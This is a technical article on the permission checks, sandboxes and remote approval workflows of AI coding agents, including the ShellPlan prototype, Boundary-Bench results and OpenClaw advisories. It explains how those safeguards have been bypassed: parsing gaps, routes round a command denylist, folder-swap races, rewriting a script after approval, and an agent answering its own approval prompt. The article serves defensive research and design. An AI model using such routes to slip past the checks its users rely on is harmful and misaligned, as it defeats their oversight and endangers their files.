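OpenAI's release notes confirm some smaller fixes. Since version 0.149.0, a resumed session keeps its saved permissions. Before that, it could silently fall back to the current defaults, which might be looser. Since version 0.169.0, on November 13, the command for non-interactive runs ignores a project's own settings if the user hasn't trusted the folder, even when the user asks for a writable sandbox. The settings in a downloaded project therefore can't affect the run until someone trusts it.

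### Sandboxes or command rules

Zed's developers make the strongest case for relying on sandboxes. Zed already had detailed command rules when they added a sandbox, and they explain why better rules wouldn't have been enough. A developer can forbid every command that starts with `git`, but an agent can still change the `.git` folder by starting Git from another program, writing a script that does so, or editing the files directly in Python. Each new rule blocks only one of these routes. A sandbox that makes `.git` read-only blocks them all, because the kernel rejects any write to the folder, whichever program attempts it.

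Zed still considers rules useful for guiding a well-behaved agent, but says they fail immediately against even a slightly sophisticated attacker. Li's results for Codex are consistent with this, since the sandbox alone prevented lasting file changes without interpreting any arguments.

However, a sandbox has to let the agent edit and delete files in the workspace, and it can't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. Li also tested Codex's `workspace-write` sandbox on the 28 commands that change project files. The sandbox blocked all eight that targeted `.git` and permitted all 20 that changed ordinary files, as its policy specifies. In a live trial, one of the permitted commands deleted the project's source folder, which the kernel treats as the same kind of action as deleting an obsolete folder at the user's request.

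Codex's danger test is supposed to catch some of these cases, but it rated 27 of the 28 commands as safe. It flagged the standard deletion command only when the command included the force option.

Because commands in the sandbox can't write to `.git`, a developer can normally recover deleted files that were already committed, but uncommitted work may be lost. OpenAI recommends committing often and starting each task with no uncommitted changes.

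A harmful edit can also take effect later. An agent confined to the workspace can add code to the project's build script, which then runs outside the sandbox if the developer builds the project in an ordinary terminal. Sometimes opening the project is enough, because code editors build parts of some projects automatically. Zed calls the list of such routes "almost endless". Reviewing the agent's changes before running them helps, though people can miss a malicious line in a long diff.

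Commands that the agent program runs itself can also escape these checks. Li found that Codex ran a Git command at startup. Git can be configured to run helper programs, so a malicious project could use that command to run one, even in read-only mode and in a folder the user hadn't trusted. Neither the permission rules nor the sandbox applied, because the model hadn't requested the command.

So a sandbox is the better way to protect everything outside the workspace, where the agent rarely needs to write. Inside the workspace, rules are still useful for blocking actions the user never wants, such as deleting a database file, though they can't be relied on to stop a determined attacker.

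### What enforced limits cost

If strict limits stopped agents from finishing their work, users would turn them off. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this cost with Boundary-Bench, a tool that adds restrictions enforced by Linux to an existing test of coding agents. They tested 12 combinations of model and agent program on 89 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each task under each of three policies:

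- The open policy gave the agent administrator rights, full network access and a writable file system.
- The second policy removed only the administrator rights.
- The strictest policy also limited the network to a fixed list of 205 domains and made most of the file system read-only.

The researchers didn't tell the agents about the limits, so agents discovered them through ordinary error messages. Before each run, automatic probes tried to break the limits, including from child processes, and the run started only if every limit held.

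Under the strictest policy, all 12 combinations solved fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate, at 7.1 percentage points, but the largest increase in cost, at 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, at 18.3 points. GPT-5.6 Luna, which ran in Codex, had the smallest increase in cost, at 16.0%, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points.

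Part of the loss was unavoidable, because seven tasks required something that the strictest policy forbids. On the other 82, average success fell less:

| Outcome on the 82 solvable tasks | Open | No administrator rights | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

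Removing the agents' administrator rights accounted for about three quarters of the 7.4-point drop. Also limiting the network and file system took off only another 1.8 points. This is encouraging for developers who run Codex on their own computers, because they normally work without administrator rights.

The drop in success was also concentrated in certain tasks. On 50 of the 82 tasks, the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy, and the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the other 32, the researchers had to write a new solution that complied with the policy, and the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. An organisation could therefore estimate how much a policy would reduce its agents' success by checking which of its usual procedures still work under it.

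Davidovich and colleagues ran two tasks 100 times under both the open and the strictest policy, using GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks under the strictest policy, almost always because the sandbox blocked the usual route and the agent built its tools from source code or looked for substitute data. The agent succeeded about as often as under the open policy on one task, but its success rate on the other fell from 90% to 29%.

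These figures don't apply directly to Codex's sandbox. Codex blocks the whole network by default, which is stricter than allowing a list of 205 domains, but a user who is present can approve an exception, which nobody could do in the benchmark. A clearer error message might also reduce some of the wasted effort, since in attempts where the agent hit the network limit, it did so 10.5 times on average.

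## ShellPlan: running exactly what was checked

A sandbox limits the damage from a misread command but doesn't prevent the misreading, because the permission check and Bash still interpret the same text separately. ShellPlan, Li's research prototype in the ParseGap paper, turns a command into a structured plan, checks the plan and then starts the programs in it directly, without passing the text to Bash or any other shell.

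ShellPlan supports only part of Bash. If a line falls outside that part, or the plan fails a check, ShellPlan holds the command for approval.

### One command from text to execution

Suppose an agent in read-only mode wants a sorted list of the lines marked TODO in a project's Python files, and proposes this command:

```
grep -n TODO *.py | sort
```

`grep` prints the matching lines with their line numbers, and the pipe (`|`) passes them to `sort`. The folder contains two Python files, `app.py` and `test.py`. ShellPlan handles the line in five steps:

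1. It compiles the line into a plan of two commands joined by a pipe. The plan records that `grep` is a program name, that `-n` and `TODO` are fixed arguments, and that `*.py` is a pattern to fill in later.
2. It checks the plan. The policy permits both programs, `grep` may take the option `-n`, and neither command writes to a file.
3. It expands the pattern itself and gets `app.py` and `test.py`.
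4. It checks the completed arguments again. It also looks up which file on the disk `grep` stands for and confirms that this file is outside the workspace, so a malicious project can't supply its own `grep`.
5. It starts the programs with `execve`, the Linux system call for running a program. According to *EXECVE(2)*, a page of the Linux manual, this call passes the arguments as a list of separate strings. `grep` receives `-n`, `TODO`, `app.py` and `test.py`, and no shell splits or expands them again.

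The check in step 4 is necessary because only the pattern is available in step 2. If the project contained a Python file with a name starting with a hyphen, expanding the pattern would put that name among the arguments, and `grep` would treat it as an option.

Because ShellPlan does the expansion itself, it can also accept variables, which Zed refuses. It fills in the value and checks the result. It stops if an unquoted variable contains a symbol such as `*`, which Bash would expand further.

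Because the check happens late, ShellPlan can stop halfway through a line of several commands: the first may already have run when the second fails its check.

### The plan grammar

Li defines a plan, *P*, and a single command, *c*, like this:

```
P ::= c  |  P ";" P  |  P "&&" P  |  P "||" P  |  P "|" P
c ::= ⟨A, w0 w1 ... wn, R⟩
```

The sign `::=` means "has one of these forms", and the bars outside quotation marks separate the forms. The symbols inside quotation marks are Bash operators. A plan is either one command or two smaller plans joined by an operator. With `;` the second plan runs after the first, with `&&` only if the first succeeds, and with `||` only if it fails. With `|` the two run at the same time, and the first one's output becomes the second one's input.

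A command has three parts:

- *A* holds any variable assignments in front of the program name.
- *w0* is the program name, and *w1* to *wn* are its arguments.
- *R* lists the redirections in the order in which they appear.

In the example, *A* and *R* are empty for both commands. The words of the first are `grep`, `-n`, `TODO` and `*.py`, and the only word of the second is `sort`.

ShellPlan requires the program name to be literal text. In Bash, a variable's value can determine which program runs, because the first word left after expansion becomes the command's name (Bash Reference Manual, *Simple Command Expansion*). ShellPlan does allow variables, patterns and nested commands in arguments. Each nested command is itself a smaller plan, so the check can apply the same rules at every level.

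ShellPlan's grammar has no loops. ShellPlan also doesn't support `cd`, which changes the working folder, or `~` as shorthand for the home folder.

### Listing what a program may do

A correct plan doesn't show what a program will do with its arguments, so Li added what the paper calls positive specifications. Each one states which options a program may take, which of them need a value, and how many file names may follow. ShellPlan asks for approval of anything the specifications don't cover.

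The specifications cover 20 programs, including `grep`, `find` and the read-only parts of Git, and can limit a program's arguments. For example, `uniq`, which drops repeated lines, may take at most one file name. `sort` may not take the options that name an output file or start a compression program. In front of a command, ShellPlan accepts only variables for the language, time zone and display.

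Lists of forbidden commands do badly in practice because an agent can often reach the same goal with a different command. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, examined 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them fragile.

The text editor `sed` needs special treatment because its arguments can contain a script in its own small language. ShellPlan first runs `sed` with the script on empty input in `sed`'s sandbox mode. According to the manual page *sed(1)*, this mode disables the three commands that run other programs and read or write other files. If `sed` rejects the script, ShellPlan asks for approval. Otherwise, it uses the same mode for the real run. This way, ShellPlan doesn't need its own parser, which might interpret the script differently from `sed`.

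GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) explains that some settings make Git execute arbitrary commands, so a Git command can be unsafe even if its arguments are harmless. Before starting Git, ShellPlan therefore reads the settings of the project's repository and any repository nested inside it, and continues only if every setting is on a permitted list. It also rejects a pipeline in which another command could write a file while Git runs, since that command might change the settings after the check.

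### Checking a file when it is opened

Under a read-only policy, ShellPlan lets commands redirect output only to `/dev/null`, which discards it. Under a policy that permits writing to the workspace, it must make sure that each output file really is in the workspace.

ShellPlan first checks the target path, before anything runs. It rejects targets outside the workspace, targets in Git's own folders, and existing files that have more than one name on the disk (hard links). Such a file can appear in the workspace under one name and in the user's home folder under another, so a write to the workspace file would also change the one in the home folder.

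Another process could still swap a folder between the check and the write, as in the attack on Zed's sandbox. The manual page *open(2)* recommends opening the folder first and then referring to the open folder instead of its path, because that reference still points to the same folder even if someone renames it.

ShellPlan follows this advice. It starts at the top of the workspace and opens one folder at a time, refusing symbolic links and confirming that each folder is still the one it checked. It then opens the file without emptying it, confirms that it is an ordinary file with a single name, and only then clears the old contents. If it emptied the file on opening, as Bash normally does for `>`, a failed check would come too late to save the contents.

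Li tested this by repeatedly replacing a folder with a link to a location outside the workspace while ShellPlan was writing to that folder. In 1,000 rounds, ShellPlan never wrote outside the workspace. It wrote inside it 83 times and otherwise failed or refused. In 741 rounds it crashed with an error its code didn't handle, because the folder had disappeared during the check. These crashes are safe for the user's files, but a finished product would need to report the problem properly.

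Li also found one gap in the protection of Git's folders. If the workspace already contained a repository assembled from symbolic links, ShellPlan didn't recognise it and allowed writes to its settings. Li then ran 52 commands to see whether this could lead to code execution. Bash ran the planted scripts in 20 cases and ShellPlan in none, because ShellPlan's separate check of Git's settings stopped them.

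### The two theorems and their assumptions

Li proves two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. The first, *single interpretation*, is that ShellPlan never passes any part of a line's text to a shell. If ShellPlan can't compile the line or the policy rejects the plan, it starts none of the line's commands and opens none of its redirection files. If the policy accepts the plan, every process that ShellPlan starts directly is either a command in the plan that passed the second check or one of a few fixed probes, such as the one that reads Git's settings.

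This theorem assumes nothing about how programs behave. It also does not establish that ShellPlan interprets a line as Bash would. If ShellPlan misreads a line, it checks and executes the same misreading. The output may be wrong, but no command runs unchecked. With an ordinary permission check, the same mistake could let a forbidden command through.

The second theorem, *effect containment*, limits what an accepted plan can do. Every program that runs is a command in the plan, a probe, or a helper that the user's trusted configuration calls for. Apart from anything those helpers write, the only files that change are permitted redirection targets, temporary files from `sort`, and the index file that Git refreshes when it reports a project's status.

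This result requires every program in the plan to have a specification. It also rests on two assumptions:

- The inherited environment variables, the configuration outside the workspace and the programs installed there are trustworthy. An attacker controls only the workspace and the text that the agent reads.
- Each program behaves as its specification implies. With the permitted options, it doesn't write other files or start programs of its own, apart from the exceptions already mentioned.

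Li tested the second assumption on particular versions of the programs. An early audit found nine options for which ShellPlan and the program differed on whether to treat the next word as the option's value. In the final version, Li found no such differences among 1,213 options. Li also tried each of the 85 permitted Git settings with nine Git subcommands, and none of the 765 runs started an unexpected program. A later release of a program could still change what a permitted option does.

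The second theorem can't cover `npm test`, `make` or `pytest` because they run the project's own code, and no list of options can limit what that code does. A user can still permit these programs, but then only the first theorem applies, which guarantees that ShellPlan starts them with the arguments it checked.

In Li's replay of recorded sessions, when the policy permitted only programs with specifications, none of the 348 commands that ShellPlan allowed had a prohibited effect, leaving aside Git's index file. When Li added `pytest` and a file comparison program to the policy, 44 of the 398 allowed commands had prohibited effects, and all 44 were runs of `pytest`. Under the same policy, Codex's rules allowed 390 commands, of which 46 had prohibited effects. Many of these effects were probably harmless, since `pytest` normally writes cache files, but ShellPlan cannot distinguish them from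 harmful ones, so a developer who lets an agent run tests still needs a sandbox.

Neither theorem covers secrets, which Li's definition of a violation also leaves out.

### Attacks blocked, and the delay

Li designed both ShellPlan and its tests, and could improve the design whenever a test exposed a weakness. A perfect score on those tests is therefore weaker evidence than a perfect score on tests from an outside group. Li has not yet released the code, but plans to do so after the paper is published and the vendors' repair period ends.

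On the 4,174 commands that Li used to test the eight products, ShellPlan allowed none that violated the read-only policy. It also allowed none of the 316 ordinary commands that such a policy should stop, but it interrupted 12 of the 161 read-only commands that the policy should allow. Mistral Vibe and Codex, the strictest of the eight products on this measure, each interrupted more than twice as many.

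A second experiment ran ten language models on 19 tasks. Nine contained an attack, six were ordinary development tasks, and four asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. Each model did every task once without a check, once with Roo Code's check, once with a remote model (DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash) judging each command, and once with ShellPlan. All the checks used the same rules, and nobody was present to approve anything.

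| Check | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | none |
| Roo Code | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

Zero successes in 90 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 4.1%. In another 250 runs with better-disguised attacks, ShellPlan again let none through, compared with 146 successes without a check. In that test, Li ran the two conditions at different times but on identical hardware.

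The six-second delay comes partly from using a remote model, and a local one might answer faster. A judge would still have to run a language model for each decision, while ShellPlan only compares a plan with lists. But the judge allowed 13 more harmless tasks to be completed than ShellPlan did.

Li also connected ShellPlan to an unmodified copy of Codex and switched off Codex's own shell tool. Five attack commands that had worked in Codex's read-only mode, where an allow rule removes the sandbox, no longer had any effect. ShellPlan never loosens a sandbox by itself, but in this setup it ran commands outside Codex's sandbox, under a user account with few privileges. A company that adopted it this way would have to add a sandbox.

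### Tasks that ShellPlan prevented

Completing 74 harmless tasks instead of 93 is a large loss, and it fell mostly on the smaller models:

| Models and check | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks asking for unsupported features completed |
|---|---|---|
| Six larger models, no check | 36 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Six larger models, ShellPlan | 36 of 36 | 20 of 24 |
| Four smaller models, no check | 17 of 24 | 16 of 16 |
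| Four smaller models, ShellPlan | 13 of 24 | 5 of 16 |

Larger models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Kimi K3, could usually rewrite a command after ShellPlan stopped it, but smaller ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B, often couldn't. ShellPlan interrupted 54 of the 100 harmless runs at least once, and the models still completed 36 of those. The smaller models completed only four fewer ordinary tasks with ShellPlan, which could be chance, so most of the measured drop in completed tasks comes from tasks that Li wrote to provoke refusals.

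Some of the lost tasks would have succeeded with a person present. But if that person approved a line that ShellPlan can't compile, there would be no plan to execute. The agent program would have to pass the text to a real shell, and the user would again be relying on two separate interpretations.

Recorded sessions better reflect everyday use. Li fixed the test procedure and the predictions before running ShellPlan on the sessions. In 48 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, ShellPlan allowed 343 of 456 read-only steps, or 75.2%, slightly more than Codex's rules did. In 12 sessions from the agent program OpenHands, it allowed none of 108. Every shell command in those sessions began with `cd`, so ShellPlan as tested would need somebody to approve each step there.

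Two commands, `cd` and `nl`, account for 198 of the 221 read-only steps that ShellPlan stopped across both sets. `nl` only adds line numbers to text, and supporting it takes one more specification. Supporting `cd` is harder because the compiler would have to track the current folder, on which every later relative path depends. Li suggests both extensions but hasn't tested them.

ShellPlan accepted only 434 (28.5%) of the 1,523 commands in NL2Bash, a collection of Bash commands paired with English descriptions. Li didn't separate the harmless commands from the rest, so the acceptance rate is a poor measure of unnecessary interruptions.

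ShellPlan is also restrictive when a policy permits changes to the workspace. Li's tests included 20 commands that change ordinary project files. ShellPlan allowed two or four of them, depending on the rules, while Codex's sandbox allowed all 20. An agent using ShellPlan would have to make most of its changes with a file editing tool instead.

### Where ShellPlan's output differs from Bash's

ShellPlan has to reproduce Bash's behaviour for every line it accepts, because the model writes its commands for Bash. Its output was identical to Bash's in all 343 comparisons on the SWE-bench Verified sessions. Li had also predicted no mismatches in NL2Bash, but found one.

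When a command is nested inside a pipeline, Bash lets it read the data coming through the pipe, but ShellPlan gives it empty input. The line runs without an error and prints a result with the data missing. This does no damage by itself, but it can be worse than a refusal if the model bases its next step on that result. Li also found a trivial difference, in which ShellPlan drops one of two slashes at the start of a folder's path.

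Li's three line-by-line audits suggest that more such differences may exist. The first found 15 separate faults, eight of them security problems. After repairs, the second found 18, six of them security problems, including a way to swap a parent folder after approval. In the third, none of the 21 new attacks that would have worked in Bash got through, but the audit did find the slash error and the unrecognised repository. The number of faults fell sharply only in the third audit, and the same person did all three.

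### Other ways to check what will run

OpenAI has published an experimental tool for Codex that uses a modified version of Bash. Before this Bash starts any program, a separate process must approve it. By then Bash has expanded the variables and patterns, so the check can examine the final arguments, as ShellPlan's does. Loops and `cd` should still work because a real shell interprets them. Redirections need another safeguard because Bash can open a file without starting a program. OpenAI runs the modified Bash in a sandbox.

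An agent program can also avoid shell text. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a permission check that can receive an action as separate fields for the operation, the full paths and the arguments. It also accepts command text, but treats pipes and nested commands as undecidable, so it couldn't approve the `grep` and `sort` example. Even with separate fields, two parts of Jing's system used the same field differently, so the check gave opposite verdicts on the same request depending on which part sent it.

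Jing also ties each approval to the exact arguments, the particular files and a fingerprint of the content. An approval works only once, and it becomes invalid if the arguments, files or content change before the action runs.

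## OpenClaw: approving a command from another device before it runs

OpenClaw, the agent with most of the advisories in Li's count, lets people approve shell commands from a browser, a phone or a chat channel. Limiting an approval to one exact action is harder when the person answers from another device. A developer at the terminal usually answers within seconds, but an answer from a phone may arrive twenty minutes later. By then a file may have changed, the connection may have dropped, or a colleague may have already answered.

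### Which machine does what

OpenClaw has a central program called the gateway, which connects the agent to chat services and other devices. A user can pair more computers with the gateway as nodes, so that the agent can run commands on them too. Under OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the machine that will run a command also holds the rules for it:

| Task | Command for the gateway machine | Command for a node |
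|---|---|---|
| Store the rules | gateway | node |
| Send out the request and collect the answer | gateway | gateway |
| Make the final check | gateway | node |
| Run the command | gateway | node |

The phone or browser only displays the request and returns an answer. The machine that runs the command also applies its own rules, so a yes isn't enough by itself. If a node's rules are stricter than the gateway's settings, the node's rules apply. This makes sense because the gateway can't check which programs and scripts are on the node's disk. On a Mac, the OpenClaw app makes the final check, and it runs nothing if it can't reach the database that holds the rules.

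By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the gateway and on nodes without requiring approval, so the protections described here apply only to users who have chosen a stricter mode.

### Seven steps from request to record

Suppose Ben has left his Mac at home as a node. From a train, he asks the agent to clear out old build files, and it proposes `python3 cleanup.py` in his project folder. This is a safe order of events, with invented times:

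| Time | Step | If the step is missing or late |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Fix the exact action | The command can change while Ben is deciding |
| 10:00:01 | Show it to Ben | He approves something he hasn't seen |
| 10:12:00 | Receive his answer | The command runs before he has decided |
| 10:12:01 | Match the answer to this request | A yes to a different command lets this one run |
| 10:12:01 | Check that nothing has changed | A different script runs under the same name |
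| 10:12:02 | Run the command once | A retry repeats the effects |
| 10:12:05 | Record the outcome | Nobody can establish later what ran |

The longest gap is the twelve minutes before Ben answers. That gives another agent or a background job plenty of time to change the folder, whereas the attack on Zed's sandbox had to fit into a few hundred microseconds.

On a Mac, OpenClaw saves the decision before it starts the command. If it marked the approval as used only after the command had finished, a crash before then would leave the approval unused, and the command could run again. If the app crashes after saving the decision but before starting the command, the command doesn't run, and Ben can ask for it again.

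### Commands that didn't wait for an answer

Until a fix in May 2026, the coding agent enowX-Coder ran shell commands immediately, without asking for approval. It requested approval only for tool calls with a path field, which shell commands lack. No later safeguard could have helped, because there was no approval request to show, match or check.

The trigger worked like a denylist, making calls with a path wait for approval and letting everything else run. A fail-closed program would hold every call unless it recognised it as one that needs no approval. A new tool, or an old one with renamed fields, would then cause an unnecessary prompt instead of an unapproved action.

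This mistake can also happen with remote approval, because the program has to send the request over a network and wait for a decision. In ordinary OpenClaw sessions, the tool call stays open until the decision arrives. If no device can show the request, OpenClaw refuses the command unless the user has chosen a looser fallback.

### A prompt that showed a different command

OSV's *CVE-2026-32971* (2026) describes a high-severity defect in the second step. For some commands that use one program to start another, OpenClaw showed only the inner command in the approval request but ran the outer program too. An attacker who could place a program on the node might therefore get it to run after a person had approved harmless-looking text.

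According to a longer entry in OSV, the defect affected versions up to 2026.3.8, and version 2026.3.11 fixed it. OpenClaw now ties the approval to the exact arguments it will execute and shows the extracted inner command only as a secondary preview. This is the right design, because a simplified version can help a reader but the approval should never depend on it.

### Matching an answer to its request

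If Ben has two requests waiting, one to clean up files and one to publish a release, a plain "yes" could refer to either. The advanced part of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* therefore requires an answer typed in chat to include the exact identifier of a pending request. If the model invents an identifier, the answer approves nothing.

The same request may appear on several devices at once. All of them read one record on the gateway, and the first valid answer settles it. Together with OpenClaw's *Approvals*, which documents the command-line tool, these pages give the following results for other answers:

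| Answer | What OpenClaw does |
|---|---|
| The same decision again | Reports that the request is already settled |
| A different decision after the first | Returns an error and keeps the first |
| An answer after the request has expired, by default after 30 minutes | Returns an error; the command doesn't run |
| An answer after the user has cancelled the agent's turn | Doesn't run the command |
| A second attempt to use a one-time approval | Refuses to run the command |

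Accepting a repeated decision without returning an error is useful on a bad connection. If Ben's phone sends his answer but gets no confirmation, the answer may or may not have arrived. The phone app then disables the buttons and reads the record again. If a colleague answered first, it shows the colleague's decision instead of Ben's.

The first answer wins, so if a colleague approves the command and Ben refuses it a second later, the approval stands. A stricter design would let a refusal override an approval until the command starts. The difference matters little for most commands, because they start soon after approval and Ben can still cancel the agent's turn.

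The program must also check who sent the answer. GitLab's *OpenClaw authorization bypass* (2026), a February advisory, describes a client that had permission to send messages but not to answer approval requests. OpenClaw refused an answer the client sent directly, but if the client sent the same answer as a chat message, OpenClaw passed it on with its own higher privileges. This violates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, because one of two routes to the same decision skipped the check. OpenClaw's documentation now advises administrators to treat permission to answer approval requests as equivalent to permission to run commands remotely.

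In a group chat, such as one on Telegram, everyone may see the request, but only people on the list of approvers can approve or refuse it. Bernstein, an agent orchestration program, also checks where an answer comes from. If somebody clicks an approval button in a different channel from the one where the request appeared, Bernstein rejects the click and logs both channels.

An agent that can control the screen might answer its own approval request. On a Mac, OpenClaw leaves its approval panels out of the agent's screenshots and blocks the built-in mouse and keyboard control while a request is pending. These measures don't cover a browser the agent controls, where the same request may be open. OpenClaw advises against combining approval prompts with unrestricted screen control for a model the user doesn't trust.

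### Folder, program and script

The text `python3 cleanup.py` doesn't fully specify what will run. In another folder, the same text runs a different script. If somebody installs another program called `python3` in a place the computer searches first, that program runs instead. The script's contents can also change.

For a command on a node, OpenClaw deals with this by having the node prepare a plan before anyone sees the request. The plan fixes the working folder, the exact arguments and, where applicable, the program's location. The gateway stores the plan with the request and sends the stored version back to the node once Ben approves. If something changes the command or folder in the meantime, OpenClaw ignores the change and runs what Ben approved. In the May 2026 version of *Exec approvals*, OpenClaw refused to run the command in that case. Both approaches keep an unapproved command from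 running, but the refusal also alerted the user that something had altered the request. OpenClaw still refuses to run the command if the environment variables have changed.

For a script, OpenClaw also keeps a snapshot of the file and refuses to run it if it has changed since the snapshot. Vulners' *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* describes a defect in earlier versions that let a caller get approval for a script, rewrite it, and run the new content under the old approval.

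In Ben's case, the sequence would be:

```
10:00  the Mac notes the folder, the program and the contents of cleanup.py
10:05  another agent edits cleanup.py
10:12  Ben approves
10:12  the Mac compares cleanup.py with its snapshot
       they differ, so the command does not run
```

Ben has to approve the new version separately. This is annoying if the edit was harmless, but neither he nor OpenClaw can determine that without another check.

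The snapshot covers only one file. If `cleanup.py` loads code from a second file in the project, a change to that file can alter what the script does without affecting the snapshot. OpenClaw calls this protection "best-effort". If OpenClaw can't identify exactly one file to check, an approval isn't enough for it to run the command. This affects package scripts, such as those that `npm test` starts.

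For those commands, OpenClaw recommends a sandbox, a separate machine, or a rule that explicitly trusts the command. Refusing is the right default, but a trust rule is looser than the approval it replaces, because a developer who can't approve a test run once may allow it permanently.

Commands on a node have another gap. If the approved line starts a shell that starts other programs, the stored plan doesn't identify those programs. The node identifies them only when the approved command arrives, so it can't detect whether somebody replaced one while Ben was deciding. On the gateway machine, OpenClaw identifies each program before the review and checks it again before launch. For writable programs, this includes a fingerprint of their contents.

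The rules can also change during the wait. If Ben's colleague forbids Python scripts on the Mac at 10:08, Ben's approval at 10:12 shouldn't count. OpenClaw checks the current rules immediately before starting the command and refuses to run it if they no longer permit it. An unrelated change to the rules doesn't invalidate the approval.

Since version 2026.8.1, "always allow" has covered a command only when it runs with the same arguments in the same folder. Permanent approvals from earlier versions weren't tied to a folder, so the upgrade deactivates them instead of assigning a folder the user may not have meant. Users have to approve those commands again, but nobody keeps a broader permission than the new version would grant.

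### When the connection drops

Suppose the gateway sends Ben's approved command to the Mac but loses the connection before it gets a result. The command may have finished, may still be running, or may never have started. If the gateway sends it again, it could run twice. That is probably harmless if the command deletes old build files, but could do harm if it changes a database or sends a payment.

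Since *v2026.8.1*, OpenClaw has reported such a result as unknown and has not retried the command. If the node explicitly refuses a command, it returns a separate result, so the agent can distinguish a command that didn't run from one that may have. After an unknown result, the user has to inspect the Mac before deciding whether to try again, because the gateway doesn't have enough information to retry the command safely.

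The same release changed how requests end. Reconnecting a device can't revive a settled request, and aborting the agent's run cancels any requests it left open. The release also fixed cancelled approvals that could replay, Mac commands that ran late after the rules had changed, and cancelled commands that a node could still start. Another fix routes simultaneous approvals to the matching prompt. The fixes were in many parts of the software, which shows how hard it is to keep several devices in agreement about one decision.

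OpenClaw's record of a decision also has one small gap. A person who refuses a request from the command line can add a reason, but OpenClaw shows it only in that person's terminal and doesn't include it in the record.

### Claude Code's Remote Control

Claude Code has a similar feature called Remote Control. Classmethod (2026) describes using it to follow a session on a Mac from an iPhone during long builds and tests. The agent keeps running on the Mac, so the phone and the Mac need the same record of which requests are waiting for an answer.

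Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists an early December fix for a bug that could make a reply run again after it had stopped at a permission prompt, if the Remote Control or cloud session restarted. It is unclear from the note whether any command ran without a new approval, but even a repeated request is a problem, because the user may have stopped the reply on purpose.

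An earlier fix addressed a similar fault in background sessions. According to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*, a turn the user had cancelled could run again after Claude Code restarted a stalled session. In both cases, the program had to keep a record across a restart that the work had stopped. It is safer to save that record before reporting the work as stopped, and to wait for the user after a restart if the record is missing.

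The opposite fault was less serious. Until a fix in March, a Remote Control session could still show "Requires Action" after somebody had answered the request, according to a copy of the release notes on changelogs-info. A user who saw this might answer again, which is harmless only if the program detects the duplicate.

On November 9, Anthropic also stopped connected devices from moving a Remote Control session to another folder. Such a move could change what a command does and which permission rules apply to it. Because the session stays in its original folder, Claude Code does not need to recheck every rule and pending request.

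Cloud sessions sometimes have to move from one machine to another. Since November 6, if Claude Code can't carry over all of a session's deny and ask rules, it drops the session's allow rules too. The user may have to approve some commands again, but the session can't keep its permissions after losing some of its restrictions.

In August, Anthropic (2026) began allowing only the user's or the organisation's settings to turn on automatic connections, though a project's settings can still turn them off. A downloaded project therefore can't open a session to remote control without the user's knowledge.

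### People who share a gateway

OpenClaw states that its approvals are "not a per-user auth boundary or filesystem read-only policy", so they don't protect people who share a gateway from one another. OpenClaw treats everyone who has logged in to the gateway as a trusted operator, and this trust extends to the paired nodes. If Ben and a colleague share a gateway, an approval prompt may stop the agent from running the wrong command on Ben's Mac, but it isn't designed to stop the colleague from running one.

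The lists of approvers and the optional user roles don't change this. According to the August release notes, roles limit what people can do within one trusted installation and don't isolate hostile users from each other. People who don't trust each other need separate installations, on computers the others can't control.

The second half of OpenClaw's statement means that once Ben approves `cleanup.py`, the script can change any file that its account or sandbox permits, including files unrelated to old builds.

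## Unattended runs and hurried approvals: what an approval request achieves

An approval request protects the user only if somebody reads it and refuses when necessary. Ben could be asleep when a request reaches his phone, or he could press yes without reading it. Agent programs differ in how they handle requests that nobody can answer, and researchers have begun to measure how well people judge the requests they do answer.

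### When nobody can answer

Suppose a team has an agent update a project's packages and run its tests every night. The agent starts with `npm install`. No rule covers this command, so the verdict is *ask*, but nobody is there to answer. If the program waits, the team finds an unfinished job in the morning. If it refuses, the agent can report the problem or do other work, but the packages stay out of date. If it runs the command, the job probably succeeds, but the packages' install scripts also run without approval.

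Four products handle this situation as follows:

| Product and setting | A call that nobody has approved | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Docker, restricted mode | refuse, unless Docker labels it safe | The job needs an allow rule for every other command |
| Gemini CLI, non-interactive mode | refuse | Ask rules act as deny rules |
| Claude Code, `denyInsteadOfPrompting` | refuse | The model can't ask the user anything |
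| Continue, unattended default | run shell commands | Mistaken and malicious commands run too |

Docker's agent program labels each call safe, destructive or unknown. According to Docker's *Permissions*, restricted mode runs safe calls, such as `ls`, and refuses the rest without asking. Docker calls this the fail-closed profile for unattended runs. An allow rule still takes precedence, so the team could permit `npm install` without unblocking anything else.

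Restricted mode runs a command that Docker labels safe even if the team's configuration has an ask rule for it. In non-interactive mode, Gemini CLI turns every ask verdict into a refusal, which is sounder because whoever wrote the rule wanted a person to look at the command first.

A Docker agent configuration can also set the default mode, including one that runs everything. The user's choice overrides this, but a team that downloads a configuration and doesn't choose a mode could start an unattended run with no approval step. Docker warns that even restricted mode isn't a security boundary and recommends a sandbox for isolation.

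When nobody can answer an approval request, refusal is the more common default. *Agent Permission Gates Research* found that Codex rejects such requests, and that OpenCode does too unless the user has turned on automatic approval. Hermes Agent, also in the audit, approved commands by default in some non-interactive settings. With refusal as the default, the team has to know in advance which commands the job needs, though a trial run with somebody present would reveal most of them.

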